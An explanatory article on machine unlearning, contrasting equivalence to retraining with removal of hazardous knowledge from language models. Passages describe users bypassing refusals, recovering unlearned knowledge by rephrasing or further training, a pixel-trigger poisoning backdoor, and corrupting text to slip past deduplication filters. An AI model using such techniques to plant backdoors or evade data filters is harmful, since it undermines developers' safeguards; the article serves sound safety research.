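# Whether equivalence to retraining is the right target for removing hazardous knowledge

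## What does it mean for a model to be equivalent to one retrained without some data?

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. Researchers usually judge it by comparing the result with a model that could have been trained from scratch without those data, and it succeeds if nobody can tell the two apart. They adopted this standard with requests to delete personal records in mind. Since about 2023, "unlearning" has also covered attempts to make language models useless for building biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and whether the standard suits that purpose is disputed.

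### Deleting a record and removing its effect

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training usually starts from random weights. An algorithm then works through a large collection of examples, the training data, and adjusts the weights a little at each step so that the model's predictions fit the examples better. An example might be a labeled photograph, a patient's medical record or a web page. After training, the model normally runs on its weights alone, without the examples.

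Suppose a customer asks a company to delete their record. Removing the row from the database keeps it out of models the company trains later, but does not change the models it has already trained. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) warns that the influence left in those models may be significant, since attackers can extract information about particular training examples from models trained in standard ways. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) points out that the attacker may need only the ability to query the model. One such attack is membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data.

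An engineer cannot find a record among a model's weights and delete it, because each training example moved many weights slightly and each weight reflects many examples. According to Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a developer can instead remove the record from the dataset, which does behave like a database, and train a new model on the rest. Data absent from training cannot have affected the new model's weights. But retraining is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models.

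The forget set, F, contains the examples in the full training dataset, D, whose influence must be removed, and the retain set, R, contains the rest. The retrained model is trained from scratch on R with the original procedure. Retraining equivalence is the requirement that an unlearned model be indistinguishable, exactly or approximately, from the retrained model. Retraining meets this requirement by definition, so research has mostly focused on achieving the same result with less computation.

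### From deletion requests to a definition

The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* described systems that could remove a piece of data along with everything computed from it. The European Union's highest court had recently recognised a "right to be forgotten", and by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling. Cao and Yang also wanted to remove bad examples that an attacker might slip into a malware detector's training data, and to stop recommendations based on data a user had deleted. One member of their lab kept getting news about the quiz show *Jeopardy!* after deleting a search for it that a friend had made on his laptop.

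Cao and Yang's method works for learning algorithms that depend on the data only through a small number of totals. For example, a simple spam filter might count how many spam messages contain a given word. If 40 of 100 do, the filter stores the two counts and estimates a probability of 40/100. To unlearn one message that contains the word, the operator subtracts one from each count and gets 39/99, the same result as a fresh count over the remaining messages. For one malware detector, the method cut the time needed to forget a bad sample from over a day of retraining to less than a second.

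The completeness of the forgetting was measured by how often the unlearned system and a retrained system gave the same prediction on the same test inputs. A shared mistake counted as agreement, just as a shared correct answer did. So from the start, the target was to match the retrained system, regardless of how much that system knew.

Two training runs on identical data usually end with different weights, because the starting weights and the order of the examples differ, so there is no single retrained model to match. Cao and Yang accepted agreement with any one of the possible retrained systems. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) gave the first definition that properly accounts for this randomness. It requires the distribution of models that unlearning might produce to equal the distribution that retraining might produce. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical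 records from half a million people, had emailed Ginart and colleagues to say that some participants had withdrawn and that researchers could no longer use their data.

Exact equality is rare outside simple models. Ginart and colleagues suggested a relaxed version, and Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) later worked one out for linear classifiers in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. Neel and colleagues then extended it to long sequences of additions and deletions. By 2021 there were several variants, all of which used the retrained model as the reference.

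### Exact and approximate equivalence

Write A for the training procedure, so that A(D) is the model it produces from D, and U for the unlearning procedure, which takes that model, the forget set and the dataset and returns a new model. Both procedures may involve chance. Exact equivalence means that the two random results have the same probability distribution:

U(A(D), F, D) has the same distribution as A(R).

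The approximate version allows a margin, set by two small numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). For every set T of possible outcomes, both of these inequalities must hold:

Pr(U(A(D), F, D) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(R) ∈ T) + δ

Pr(A(R) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · Pr(U(A(D), F, D) ∈ T) + δ

Equivalence here means (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, which limits, in both directions, how far the probability of any outcome may differ between two random procedures. An outcome is any property the resulting model may or may not have, such as answering a certain question correctly.

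With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. If an outcome has a probability of 2% under retraining, its probability after unlearning can be at most about 2.2%, by the first inequality, and at least about 1.8%, by the second. Raising δ to 0.01 would add one percentage point to the upper limit, bringing it to about 3.2%. Guo and colleagues explain δ as an upper limit on the probability that the bound set by ε fails.

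Without the second inequality, an outcome that occurs in 2% of retraining runs might never occur after unlearning, and anyone who saw that outcome would know that the model had been retrained rather than unlearned. The two-sided bound also rules out forgetting too much. If 90% of retrained models answer a question about the forget set correctly because the retain set also contains the answer, then with the same ε and δ, at most about 11% of unlearned models may get it wrong. An unlearning method that made every model fail the question would therefore violate the definition, as would one that left the forget set's influence in place.

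The definition uses probabilities rather than distances between weights because unlearned weights can be very close to retrained ones and still reveal the deleted data. Guo and colleagues show this with a toy linear model in which each weight depends on a single training example. The weight is zero if the example was absent from training and nonzero if it was present. An approximate method might shrink the weight almost to zero, but any observer who found the tiny remaining value would still know that the example had been there. Their remedy is to add enough random noise during training to hide such residues.

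Equivalence also depends on what the observer can see. In the strictest reading, the outcomes being compared are the weights themselves. Neel and colleagues distinguish a requirement that covers everything the system stores from a weaker one that covers only the published model, which lets the operator keep some secret working state. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, also allow comparisons of behaviour over a chosen range of prompts. They consider several measures of distance reasonable, provided the comparison is always with a model retrained without F.

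### Differential privacy

The inequalities come from differential privacy, an older standard for releasing results computed from personal data. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record,

Pr(A(D) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D′) ∈ T) + δ

for every set T. The second inequality comes for free, because D and D′ can trade places. Here the guarantee concerns training itself and covers every record in advance, whereas unlearning starts from a model that may depend heavily on a record and repairs it after someone asks.

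If a model was trained with differential privacy, it is already close, in the sense of the inequalities, to one trained without any given record, so leaving it unchanged counts as successfully removing that record. Guo and colleagues explain that an algorithm that never memorized the data has nothing to remove. But data can also be easy to remove from a model that is not differentially private. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores its examples and compares each new input with them, so an example can be deleted from it immediately and exactly.

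Ginart and colleagues illustrate the difference between deletion and privacy with a procedure that prints out its entire dataset. It would support perfect deletion, since one could run it again without the deleted record, but it would offer no privacy. Retraining equivalence guarantees that the deleted record has no influence on the model, but it doesn't guarantee privacy for the records that remain.

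### The memorization score

Some examples change a model far more than others. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a way to measure one part of this, the effect an example has on the model's prediction for that same example. For example i, with input x and label y, and with f standing for the trained model,

mem(A, D, i) = Pr(f(x) = y when f comes from A(D)) − Pr(f(x) = y when f comes from A(D without i)).

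The memorization score is how much more likely a model is to predict an example correctly when that example was in its training data than when it was not. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, illustrate a high score with a photograph of a cat that somebody has labelled "chair". Some invented numbers show the contrast with an ordinary photograph:

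- Cat labelled "chair": 0.95 with the example in training, 0.02 without it, so the score is 0.93.
- Cat labelled "cat": 0.99 with the example in training, 0.98 without it, so the score is 0.01.

The model could learn the first label only from that one photograph. It could learn the second from photographs of thousands of other cats, so a retrained model would still call the animal a cat, and an equivalent unlearned model has to do the same. Triantafillou and colleagues state the general rule that equivalence removes only the additional knowledge gained from training on the forget set.

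The score measures only how much an example affects the model's prediction for that same example, so an example with a score near zero may still have shifted the weights or changed other predictions. Each example in a group can also have a low score even though removing the whole group would have a large effect. If a dataset has two copies of the mislabelled cat, removing one changes little because the model still learns the label from the other, but removing both changes the prediction completely.

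### How safety work took over the word

Most early unlearning research dealt with particular records or facts. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a language model forget a whole fictional world. When asked who Harry Potter is, the altered model described a British actor, writer and director. Safety researchers wanted to do something similar with hazardous knowledge, meaning information or skill that would help someone cause serious harm. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) listed unlearning as a way to remove hazardous capabilities and noted that it originated in work on privacy and copyright. When Barez and colleagues surveyed the area in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), existing research still focused mainly on privacy and data removal.

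Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found many ways around refusals. Equivalence to a model retrained without hazardous data is appealing for safety because a user who got past a refusal would gain little if the model lacked the knowledge.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, to measure progress. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. The questions cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous material or leads up to it, and the team removed anything it judged sensitive. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a high score does not show that it could help much, because it may be unable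 to combine what it knows.

In an early version of the paper, its unlearning method lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open language model, on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The method seemed to have removed nearly all of the targeted knowledge with little loss of general knowledge. Yoon and colleagues recount that researchers have since often recovered supposedly forgotten content from unlearned models by rephrasing the questions or training the models a little further.

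That experiment did not include a retrained model. Li and colleagues wanted scores close to guessing and an effect that reached well beyond the documents they used for unlearning. A model retrained without those documents might score 29% on the biosecurity questions, or it might score 60% because the rest of its training data contained much of the same information. In either case, an unlearned model that matched it would satisfy retraining equivalence. Yoon and colleagues conclude that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability, and they would keep the term "machine unlearning" for the older, data-based goal. Triantafillou and colleagues do the reverse and call the older goal "untraining".

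Retraining equivalence may not be enough for safety, because a retrained model may still contain the knowledge developers wanted to remove, or be able to infer it. It may also be stricter than privacy requires, because the original model's behavior on a person's record may already be almost identical to a retrained model's.

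## Is hazardous knowledge the same thing as a set of training examples?

Retraining equivalence starts from a forget set, a list of the training examples to remove. In a privacy request the list is usually easy to write, because a person's records belong on it whatever they contain. Developers trying to remove hazardous knowledge start with something the model should be unable to do, and have to work out which training examples, if any, correspond to it.

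### Harm from a record and harm from a conclusion

The inequalities in the definition of equivalence come from differential privacy, which rests on a decision about which harms to count. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, explains this decision with a story about a smoker called Mary. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would have risen just as much without her in the study, because the researchers would have reached the same finding from everyone else's data. So the harm came from the finding, not from her taking part. The finding also helped her, since she went on to join a programme to stop smoking. Differential privacy guarantees only that taking part makes almost no difference to what happens to Mary. It doesn't protect her from the finding itself, because that would defeat the purpose of medical research.

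Some people in the field are dissatisfied with this. In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Mittal, Liu and Chakraborty describe an attack that inferred people's locations from differentially private statistics by using information about their friends. They add that withdrawing your genetic record from a database may not keep it secret if a close relative's record stays in. Frank McSherry, who helped define differential privacy in 2006, replied in a comment under their post that the guarantee conceals the data that comes *from* each individual, not all data *about* them. He doubted that learning about someone from other people's data counts as a breach of privacy, and wondered whether anyone has the right to suppress a relative's genome to protect their own.

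Like differential privacy, retraining equivalence allows a model to infer things about a person from other people's data. A model retrained without Mary's record may still predict that she is at risk of cancer because it learned about smoking from other patients, and an equivalent unlearned model may predict it too. If Mary objected only to the use of her record, the developer has done what she asked.

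Safety work can't make this allowance. Someone who plans an attack with a model's help gains as much from a fact the model learned from a thousand textbooks as from one it learned from a single leaked report. The potential victims did not supply the data, and no one who did can protect them by withdrawing it. In Dwork's terms, all of the harm comes from the conclusion, and differential privacy deliberately does not try to prevent that kind of harm.

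### A lower limit on what the unlearned model may know

Because the two-sided bound rules out forgetting too much, equivalence requires the unlearned model to keep leftover hazardous knowledge.

Suppose a retrained model answers a certain hazardous question correctly with probability 0.60, and let p be the corresponding probability for the unlearned model. Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, so that e^ε is about 1.105. Applied to the outcome "correct", the two inequalities give

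0.60 / 1.105 ≤ p ≤ 0.60 × 1.105, or about 0.54 ≤ p ≤ 0.66.

A wrong answer is an outcome too, and after retraining it has probability 0.40. So

0.40 / 1.105 ≤ 1 − p ≤ 0.40 × 1.105, or about 0.36 ≤ 1 − p ≤ 0.44.

The second line puts p between about 0.56 and 0.64, which is the narrower range and therefore the one that matters.

If the question has four options, a safety team would like p to be 0.25, the result of guessing. A method that achieved this would violate the definition. The team could loosen the definition by raising ε to about 0.88, but that would also admit a model that answers correctly 83% of the time. Dropping one of the two inequalities would not help, because the other still applies to both right and wrong answers. The team would have to limit only the outcomes it considers dangerous, which would no longer require equivalence to retraining.

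In privacy work, the lower limit is useful because a model that did unusually badly on one patient's record would reveal that the patient had asked for deletion. A developer who removes weapons knowledge usually doesn't need to hide the removal.

Yoon and colleagues accept that unlearning should leave a capability in place if the retrained model has it. They point out that a model can lower its score towards zero by refusing every question about the forget set, but this moves it away from the retrained model, which might still give partly correct answers.

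### Untraining and concept removal

Triantafillou and colleagues trace the difficulty to the use of "unlearning" for two different aims, which they distinguish by analogy with training and learning. Training fits a model to a finite set of examples, while learning, in their usage, means getting better at examples outside that set. The first aim, untraining, reverses only the fit to the listed forget examples, so its reference point is a model retrained without them. The second, concept removal, removes a whole topic or ability, including what the model learned from unlisted examples.

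To define concept removal they need a second set. The full concept set, F_full, contains every training example that carries the concept, whether or not anyone has found it. The forget set F holds some representative examples from F_full. An algorithm U then removes the concept if

U(A(D), F, D) is indistinguishable from A(D without F_full).

The algorithm still receives only F, but it has to produce the model that would have resulted from leaving out all of F_full. In other words, it must generalise from a sample, as learning does. The proposal keeps the idea of matching a retrained model and changes which retrained model to match. (A related idea, distributional unlearning, describes the unwanted material by a probability distribution instead.)

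Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes. The forget set consists of one star and two circles, and the remaining data include several other circles but fewer stars. After untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly, because it can learn about circles from the other circles, but it gets the star wrong. Removing the concept "circle or star" makes the model get both kinds of shape wrong.

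How much untraining changes a model depends partly on the memorization scores of the forget examples and partly on their cross-influence, the effect of one example on the prediction for another. For examples i and j,

xinf(A, D, i, j) = Pr(f(x_j) = y_j when f comes from A(D)) − Pr(f(x_j) = y_j when f comes from A(D without i)).

When memorization and cross-influence are both low, untraining should leave the model unchanged. When memorization is high and cross-influence is low, untraining worsens the model's predictions only for examples in the forget set. It also worsens predictions for other examples only when both are high.

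Widely repeated information tends to fall into the first case. Suppose that 1,000 web pages explain how a certain kind of lock works and a developer lists 50 of them for removal. Because the other 950 remain, an ideal untraining algorithm would return the original model almost unchanged. Concept removal would require a large change, because its target is a model that had seen none of the 1,000 pages.

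The contrast is starker for a model trained with differential privacy. Deleting one record requires no change to the model, although for k records the guarantee weakens from ε to kε. But the same model may have learned the topic very well, and removing the topic would require changing the model substantially.

The two aims also call for different tests. After untraining, a membership inference attack should fail to detect that the forget examples were in the training data. But the model may still contain knowledge of the topic, and the same attack might succeed on other examples of it that were left out of the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore consider membership inference on the forget set the wrong test for whether a dangerous ability has been removed.

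They also note that researchers who work on large language models often start from a finished model whose training data they do not control. The documents in their forget set may never have been in the training data D. If so, untraining has nothing to remove, and retraining without those documents repeats the original procedure and reproduces the hazardous knowledge. The definition of concept removal could still include such documents as outside examples of the concept.

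### When developers find only some of the bad data

Experimenters can measure the gap between F and F_full if they plant the unwanted material themselves. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) does this with image classifiers. In its scenario, a developer learns after training that someone tampered with the data. The developer carefully checks a random sample of the dataset and finds a representative fraction of the altered images, but not the rest.

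The team altered images in two ways. For a poisoning attack, they turned 0.3% of an image's pixels white near the bottom right corner and relabelled the image as class zero, which teaches a model to put anything with that white pattern in class zero. For a mislabelling attack, they took two classes, cats and dogs in one dataset and maples and oaks in another, and gave half the images in each class the other's label. The altered images made up 1% of the training data, except in the cat-and-dog experiment, where the team needed 10% to see a clear effect.

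Each unlearning method then received between 10% and 100% of the altered images as its forget set. The team measured the resulting model's accuracy on new images from the affected group, meaning those with the white pattern or from the two confused classes, and separately on everything else.

Retraining from scratch without the altered images worked best when all of them were known, but it did not remove the harm even when 80% were known. If 1% of a 50,000-image dataset is altered, a developer who finds 400 of the 500 altered images leaves 100 in the retain set, and the retrained model learns the false pattern from those. The standard definition still counts this as complete success. Most methods that imitate retraining with less compute also needed most of the altered images to be known.

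The exception was Selective Synaptic Dampening, a method that shrinks the weights that are unusually important to the forget set. It removed the effect of the poisoning when the developer knew only 10% of the poisoned images. A developer who wanted the backdoor gone therefore had a better option than the retrained model. But the method significantly lowered overall accuracy on the poisoned datasets, and it failed completely against mislabelling. None of the methods that Goel and colleagues tried handled both attacks.

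Later work has tried to close the gap by finding more of the bad data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) introduced a way to trace a model's abnormal behaviour back to the training examples responsible, starting from as little as one affected test image. Retraining without those examples removed several kinds of poisoning. This supports retraining as a remedy, provided someone first enlarges the forget set. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats that a naively retrained model is not the gold standard when altered data may remain in the retain set.

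It may not always be possible to find the rest of the poisoned examples. Goel and colleagues cite results in learning theory which suggest that a small sample may not be enough to identify a subtle manipulation in complicated data. Their own small colour images each contain 3,072 numbers, and they had at most 500 poisoned examples to learn from. Even a complete list does not guarantee success. Yoon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pawelczyk and others in which existing methods often failed to remove the effects of poisoning even though the forget set contained all the poisoned samples. Those failures were due to the methods, since the retrained model would have been a good target.

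Planted errors are probably easier to remove than hazardous knowledge. The experimenters know exactly which images belong to F_full, and nothing in the clean data leads a model to associate white pixels with class zero. Correcting the error also makes the model more accurate. Information about dangerous chemistry, by contrast, is largely true, and ordinary chemistry supports it, so a developer who removes it has to expect some loss of accuracy.

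### Deleting data or setting a policy

Yoon and colleagues distinguish dataset-defined deletion, in which someone supplies a precise forget set and the developer removes its influence, from policy-defined control, in which someone decides what the model should and should not do. A request to make a model forget how to build a bomb is a policy, because somebody has to decide whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or also broadly relevant chemistry.

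The same problem arises with harmless requests. If we remove from a model the fact that Paris is the capital of France, should we also remove the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? Removing knowledge of Stephen King could mean removing facts about his life, his books, quotations from them or their film adaptations. Researchers have proposed maps of related facts to settle such questions, but Yoon and colleagues reply that whoever draws the map still has to choose how far it extends, and the training data do not determine that choice.

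Their main objection is that, even if everyone agreed on the boundary, success would depend on what the model does, not on which data had influenced it. They therefore disagree with Triantafillou and colleagues about more than the word "unlearning". If concept removal has a reference model, researchers can in principle train that model, study it and compare others with it. If removing hazardous knowledge is a policy, the standard is a written description of acceptable behaviour, which a developer might meet with refusals or a filter that blocks dangerous answers.

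Yoon and colleagues also consider the objection that a retrained model is the wrong reference. Such a model may produce plausible but false answers once the relevant evidence is gone, or it may still answer correctly because the retain set contains duplicates, paraphrases or independent accounts of the same information. They agree that both can happen, but reply that machine unlearning doesn't guarantee either truthful answers or silence. If the answer appears in data the developer is allowed to use, a correctly unlearned model should be able to give it, and requiring the model to withhold it is a matter of policy rather than unlearning.

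The reply works as a defence of equivalence for deletion requests, but it is also a concession on safety, because a developer worried about weapons wants the answer gone wherever the model learned it.

Still, a standard of equivalence to retraining can catch effects of the training data that a standard based on answers alone can miss. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another company's model. When asked to unlearn the solutions, the developer makes the model fail on the original problems, but it remains better at new problems than it would have been without the solutions. A test on the original problems would suggest that the unlearning had worked, but a comparison with a retrained model would reveal the extra skill.

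They also recommend giving a model some harmless additional training, or making other small changes to it. If the forgotten material comes back in the unlearned model but would not in a retrained one, its influence was still there. Safety teams need this check, especially when they publish a model's weights, because users can then do the extra training themselves. A retrained model can therefore help show how thoroughly a developer has removed something, even if it is a poor guide to what should be removed.

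### Information that the training data never state

Bogen and colleagues sort the possible targets of unlearning by how they relate to the training data. Observed information appears explicitly in the data, such as "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". Latent information does not, but a trained model can produce it from the patterns it has learned. For example, if the data state that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday and that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model might conclude that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. The more complex kinds of latent information are what they call higher-order concepts, which include knowledge of Spiderman, artistic styles and the ability to reason mathematically. They admit that the line between a simple deduction and a higher-order concept is arbitrary.

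A developer can find and delete observed information in a dataset. There is no sentence about Carlos being in Philadelphia to delete, so the developer would have to realise which other sentences lead to it. Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people hope for from unlearning and what its methods do:

- Suppressing an output does not remove the training data's influence from the model.
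- Removing training data does not reliably suppress the output.
- A model is not the same thing as its outputs, which also depend on what the user puts in the prompt.
- Outputs are not the same thing as the uses people make of them.
- Removal and suppression can both affect information that nobody meant to target.

The image generator CommonCanvas illustrates the second mismatch. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, so it resembles a model retrained without Disney's copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still produce a recognisable likeness when prompted with "Mickey Mouse", because the licensed images include personal photographs that show him. Similarly, a model that has learned what phone numbers look like could still generate one that was removed from its training data.

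The third and fourth mismatches limit what even a perfectly chosen forget set can achieve. A user can paste the missing information into the prompt, and the model may then reason with it as though it had never been removed. Someone who already has dangerous instructions from another source might need only an explanation of a difficult step, or one detail that is harmless by itself. Whether the answer is hazardous then depends on what the user already knows, which isn't recorded in the training data.

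### Enlarging the forget set

A natural fix is to enlarge the forget set until it equals F_full. Untraining and concept removal would then be the same task, and the two-sided bounds would begin to help safety. Suppose a model retrained without F_full can only guess at the hazardous question and answers correctly with probability 0.25. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an equivalent unlearned model would have to answer correctly with probability between about 0.23 and 0.28.

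Removing material from the training data looks workable in some cases. Bogen and colleagues mention intimate images shared without consent and the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as data that developers may be able to remove. A reviewer can recognise such material from its content, and a model trained without it loses little that most users would want.

Bogen and colleagues' example of a high school chemistry curriculum is much harder. The lessons are there for good reasons, but together they make it possible to derive formulas for toxic molecules (though a formula alone is not enough to make the substance). A model retrained with the lessons in the retain set may be able to derive the formulas. Removing the lessons would also remove school chemistry, which Bogen and colleagues consider likely to be too broad. They make the same point about Spiderman, since deleting everything about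 comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form would remove far more than knowledge of Spiderman.

The trouble arises partly because an example can "carry" a concept in two senses. In the narrower sense, the example is about the concept. A reviewer could identify such examples, but the chemistry lessons would stay in the training data. In the broader sense, the example contributes to what the model learns about the concept, so the lessons belong in F_full along with a great deal else. How much the narrower sense misses depends on how well models can combine the facts that remain, which researchers have tested.

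Putting every example with a large cross-influence on the hazardous answers into F_full would not settle the wider reading, because it runs into the same problem as the two copies of the mislabelled cat. Measured one at a time, the lessons on chemical bonds would each appear to have little influence, even if removing them all would leave the model unable to derive any formula. Measuring groups of lessons would avoid this, but someone would first have to decide which groups to try.

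Some abilities may have no F_full under either reading. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to concepts for which removing a well-defined subset of the data gives a meaningful reference model. They exclude general capabilities such as edge detection (finding the outlines of objects in an image), because many different training examples can produce it and no subset is the natural one to remove.

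Many of the abilities that worry safety researchers may be learned from many training examples, like edge detection, rather than from a few, like a phone number. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* ranks what a model can do by how hard it is to trace back to the data. Individual data points are the easiest to trace, followed by general knowledge spread over many examples. Knowledge that is dangerous in some settings and useful in others, such as details of software vulnerabilities that security professionals need, is harder. Capabilities that arise when a model combines several basic skills, such as understanding language and reasoning, are the hardest.

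One of the paper's examples is a model that rebuilds a security exploit from basic programming concepts after developers have tried to remove the ability. Deleting every document about exploits could still leave the programming lessons that make this possible. If the developers deleted those too, the reference model would be unable to program. Removing knowledge of vulnerabilities may also reduce safety, since a model without it might fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws in new code.

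## Can a retrained model work out a removed fact from the data that remain?

A developer who deletes every document they recognise as hazardous still trains the new model on the remaining data. A deleted fact may survive in those data because another document repeats it in slightly different words, because other facts imply it, or because many documents each hint at it faintly. Even if nothing survives, a user can type the fact into the prompt after training. Researchers have tested all of these possibilities, mostly with harmless text and invented facts.

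### Copies that escape deletion

The definition of equivalence compares an unlearned model with a retrained one, which people rarely train in practice. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained one in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They first trained language models of four sizes on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages (a token is a word or part of a word). They then searched for memorized passages by giving each model the first 25 tokens of a document and checking whether it continued with exactly the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion weights reproduced 151,598 passages. The team deleted those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

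The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Deleting exact matches had removed only 0.05% of the training text and had missed copies with small differences. The team looked up a random sample of the passages the model could still complete and found near-copies of every one. Some were boilerplate, such as a genealogy website's questions about a family's origins and coat of arms, which the site repeats with only the surname changed. Another was a standard definition of dyslexia.

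Liu and colleagues also tried stricter filters, the strictest of which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The model could then complete only about 1% of the passages, but the filter removed about 31% of the training data, presumably because many five-token strings are ordinary phrases. Much of what the model could still complete was predictable from its opening, such as counting in Roman numerals. The team found no case in which a model had composed a deleted passage from anything other than similar text or a recognisable pattern.

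Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a model of similar size and about six times as much training text. The model completed 74.4% of the test passages, none of which it had seen verbatim. In the same training run, they included benchmark questions with their answers to test how many copies it takes to affect the model's score. Four copies of a question raised the score on such questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. A few leftover copies of a hazardous fact may therefore have little effect on a small model, but larger models retain more. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the number of memorized passages rose from 76,648 in the smallest model to 175,813 in the largest.

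Completing a passage is an imperfect test of knowledge. The tester supplies half of the text, so a user would need to have that half already. The test can also miss knowledge that survives. A filter that compares strings lets paraphrases through, and a model can learn the fact from a paraphrase without learning the original wording. The retrained model might then fail to complete the passage but still answer a question about it. Similarly, Bogen and colleagues warn that a model retrained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman might still produce pictures that resemble him.

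Someone could also hide a text from such filters on purpose. Liu and colleagues took passages too recent for existing models to have seen and made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each, none of which shared a long string with the original. They trained the models a little further on these versions. Even a model with half a billion weights learned to reproduce one passage exactly from versions in which random tokens had replaced about half of the text. Randomly changing the case of letters generally worked too, while cutting the text into chunks of 25 tokens mostly failed. Larger models tended to succeed more often with the same corruption.

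A more thorough search for near-copies would bring the forget set closer to the full concept set, but it won't help when a retrained model can work out the fact from documents that never state it.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call a fact deeply unlearned if nobody can deduce it from what the model still knows. Let K be the set of facts the model knew at first and X the set that an unlearning method removed. For any set of facts S, write Ω(S) for S together with everything that follows from it under a fixed list of logical rules. The method has deeply unlearned the target fact k if

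k is not in Ω(K without X).

Here is a slightly extended version of their example, with four facts about an invented family:

- Camila's child is Wyatt (the target).
- Wyatt's mother is Camila.
- Camila's husband is Xavier.
- Wyatt's father is Xavier.

The second fact implies the target directly. The third and fourth imply it together, by a rule that a husband's child is also his wife's child (the rule ignores stepchildren). To remove the target deeply, a method therefore also has to remove the second fact and either the third or the fourth. There are two smallest sets it could remove, each with three facts, counting the target.

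Wu and colleagues score a method on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a smallest sufficient set that the method removed. If there are several such sets, they use the one it came closest to removing. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the method kept. A method that removed only the first two facts would have a recall of 2/3 and an accuracy of 1. One that removed all four would have a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0, because it also removed the one fact it could have kept.

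Retraining does poorly on this test. If each fact appears in its own training document and the developer retrains without the document that states the target, the other three facts stay in the model, so recall is 1/3. An unlearned model that passed the test would lack facts that the retrained model has, so it would violate retraining equivalence. The two standards agree only if the developer adds the supporting facts to the forget set.

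To test four unlearning methods, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as birthplaces and jobs, and wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. They taught these facts to four language models and used each method to try to remove 55 of the family facts, one at a time. No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy, on average, for any of the models. The best result came from gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the target fact. On Llama 2 7B, a small open model, it kept only 77% of the other facts once recall had reached 0.8.

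Removing the target alone was much easier, and gradient ascent did it with little other loss. Deep unlearning was harder because a single target could require the removal of more than ten facts. Most of the damage was to closely related material. After gradient ascent, the two larger models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

### Searching for the facts to cut

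Wu and colleagues wrote the rules themselves, so they knew which facts supported each target. A developer working with a real model has to find those facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to automate the search. For example, the target might be the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, two Harry Potter characters, are siblings. The method prompts the model for facts about Ron, then for facts about each person it mentions, and so on, to find chains of facts that lead to Ginny. It also reads candidate names from the model's internal layers, because the model may associate Ron with people it leaves out of its answer. Another model checks whether each chain supports the target.

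The method then chooses a set of facts whose removal breaks every chain it has found. To break the chain that runs through Ron and Ginny's father, for example, it has to remove only one of the two links. It gives more weight to facts the model is more confident in and chooses the set with the lowest total weight, which is meant to protect what the model knows best.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea with five unlearning methods on two recent open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, with 100 target facts for each. The table below gives the results for one method, which makes the unwanted answers less likely while continuing to train the model on other material. The "chains broken" score is 0 if the model is as confident in the supporting facts as before and 1 if every chain has a broken link. The other score is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer is unchanged.

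| Facts removed | Qwen: chains broken | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: chains broken | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

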